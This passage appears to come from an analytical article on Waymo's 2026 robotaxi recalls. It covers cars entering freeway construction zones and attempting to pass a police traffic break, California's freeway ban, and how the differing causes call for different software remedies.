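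On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross and then "slow but not stop", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This fallback was too weak because the car could still drive into the water.

The most serious restrictions followed incidents at freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars entered these zones at speed because they failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

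These causes call for different remedies. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the singleton rule will let the car continue. The remedy is better perception or an independent check, such as a current map of closures. If the software recognizes the construction zone and enters it to avoid something else, its uncertainty may be low. In that case, the fault is in how it ranks the two dangers.

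Waymo's corrections after similar incidents in May did not prevent new ones. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The department called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

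The maneuver on Interstate 280 was a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, which is a sensible fallback for a driver who doesn't understand what is happening. The Waymo car tried to get past, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that it briefly entered the emergency lane.

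Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every city where it had offered them but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

TecnoAndroid reports that the recall for closed freeway lanes lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. The eleven incidents show that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem, but they don't give a failure rate without the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

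The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The Straits Times reports that Waymo completed a software update for such situations on November 6. The case complicates any attempt to make cars cross dark intersections more decisively, because officers are especially likely to be directing traffic during a power cut.

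When Waymo filed the recall, it had no permanent fix for the problem with closed freeway lanes, and it kept its driverless cars off freeways as an interim remedy. Here the operator abstains before a trip begins. This needs no remote assistant and leaves no car stopped in a fast lane, but it also rules out every freeway trip that the cars would have completed safely.
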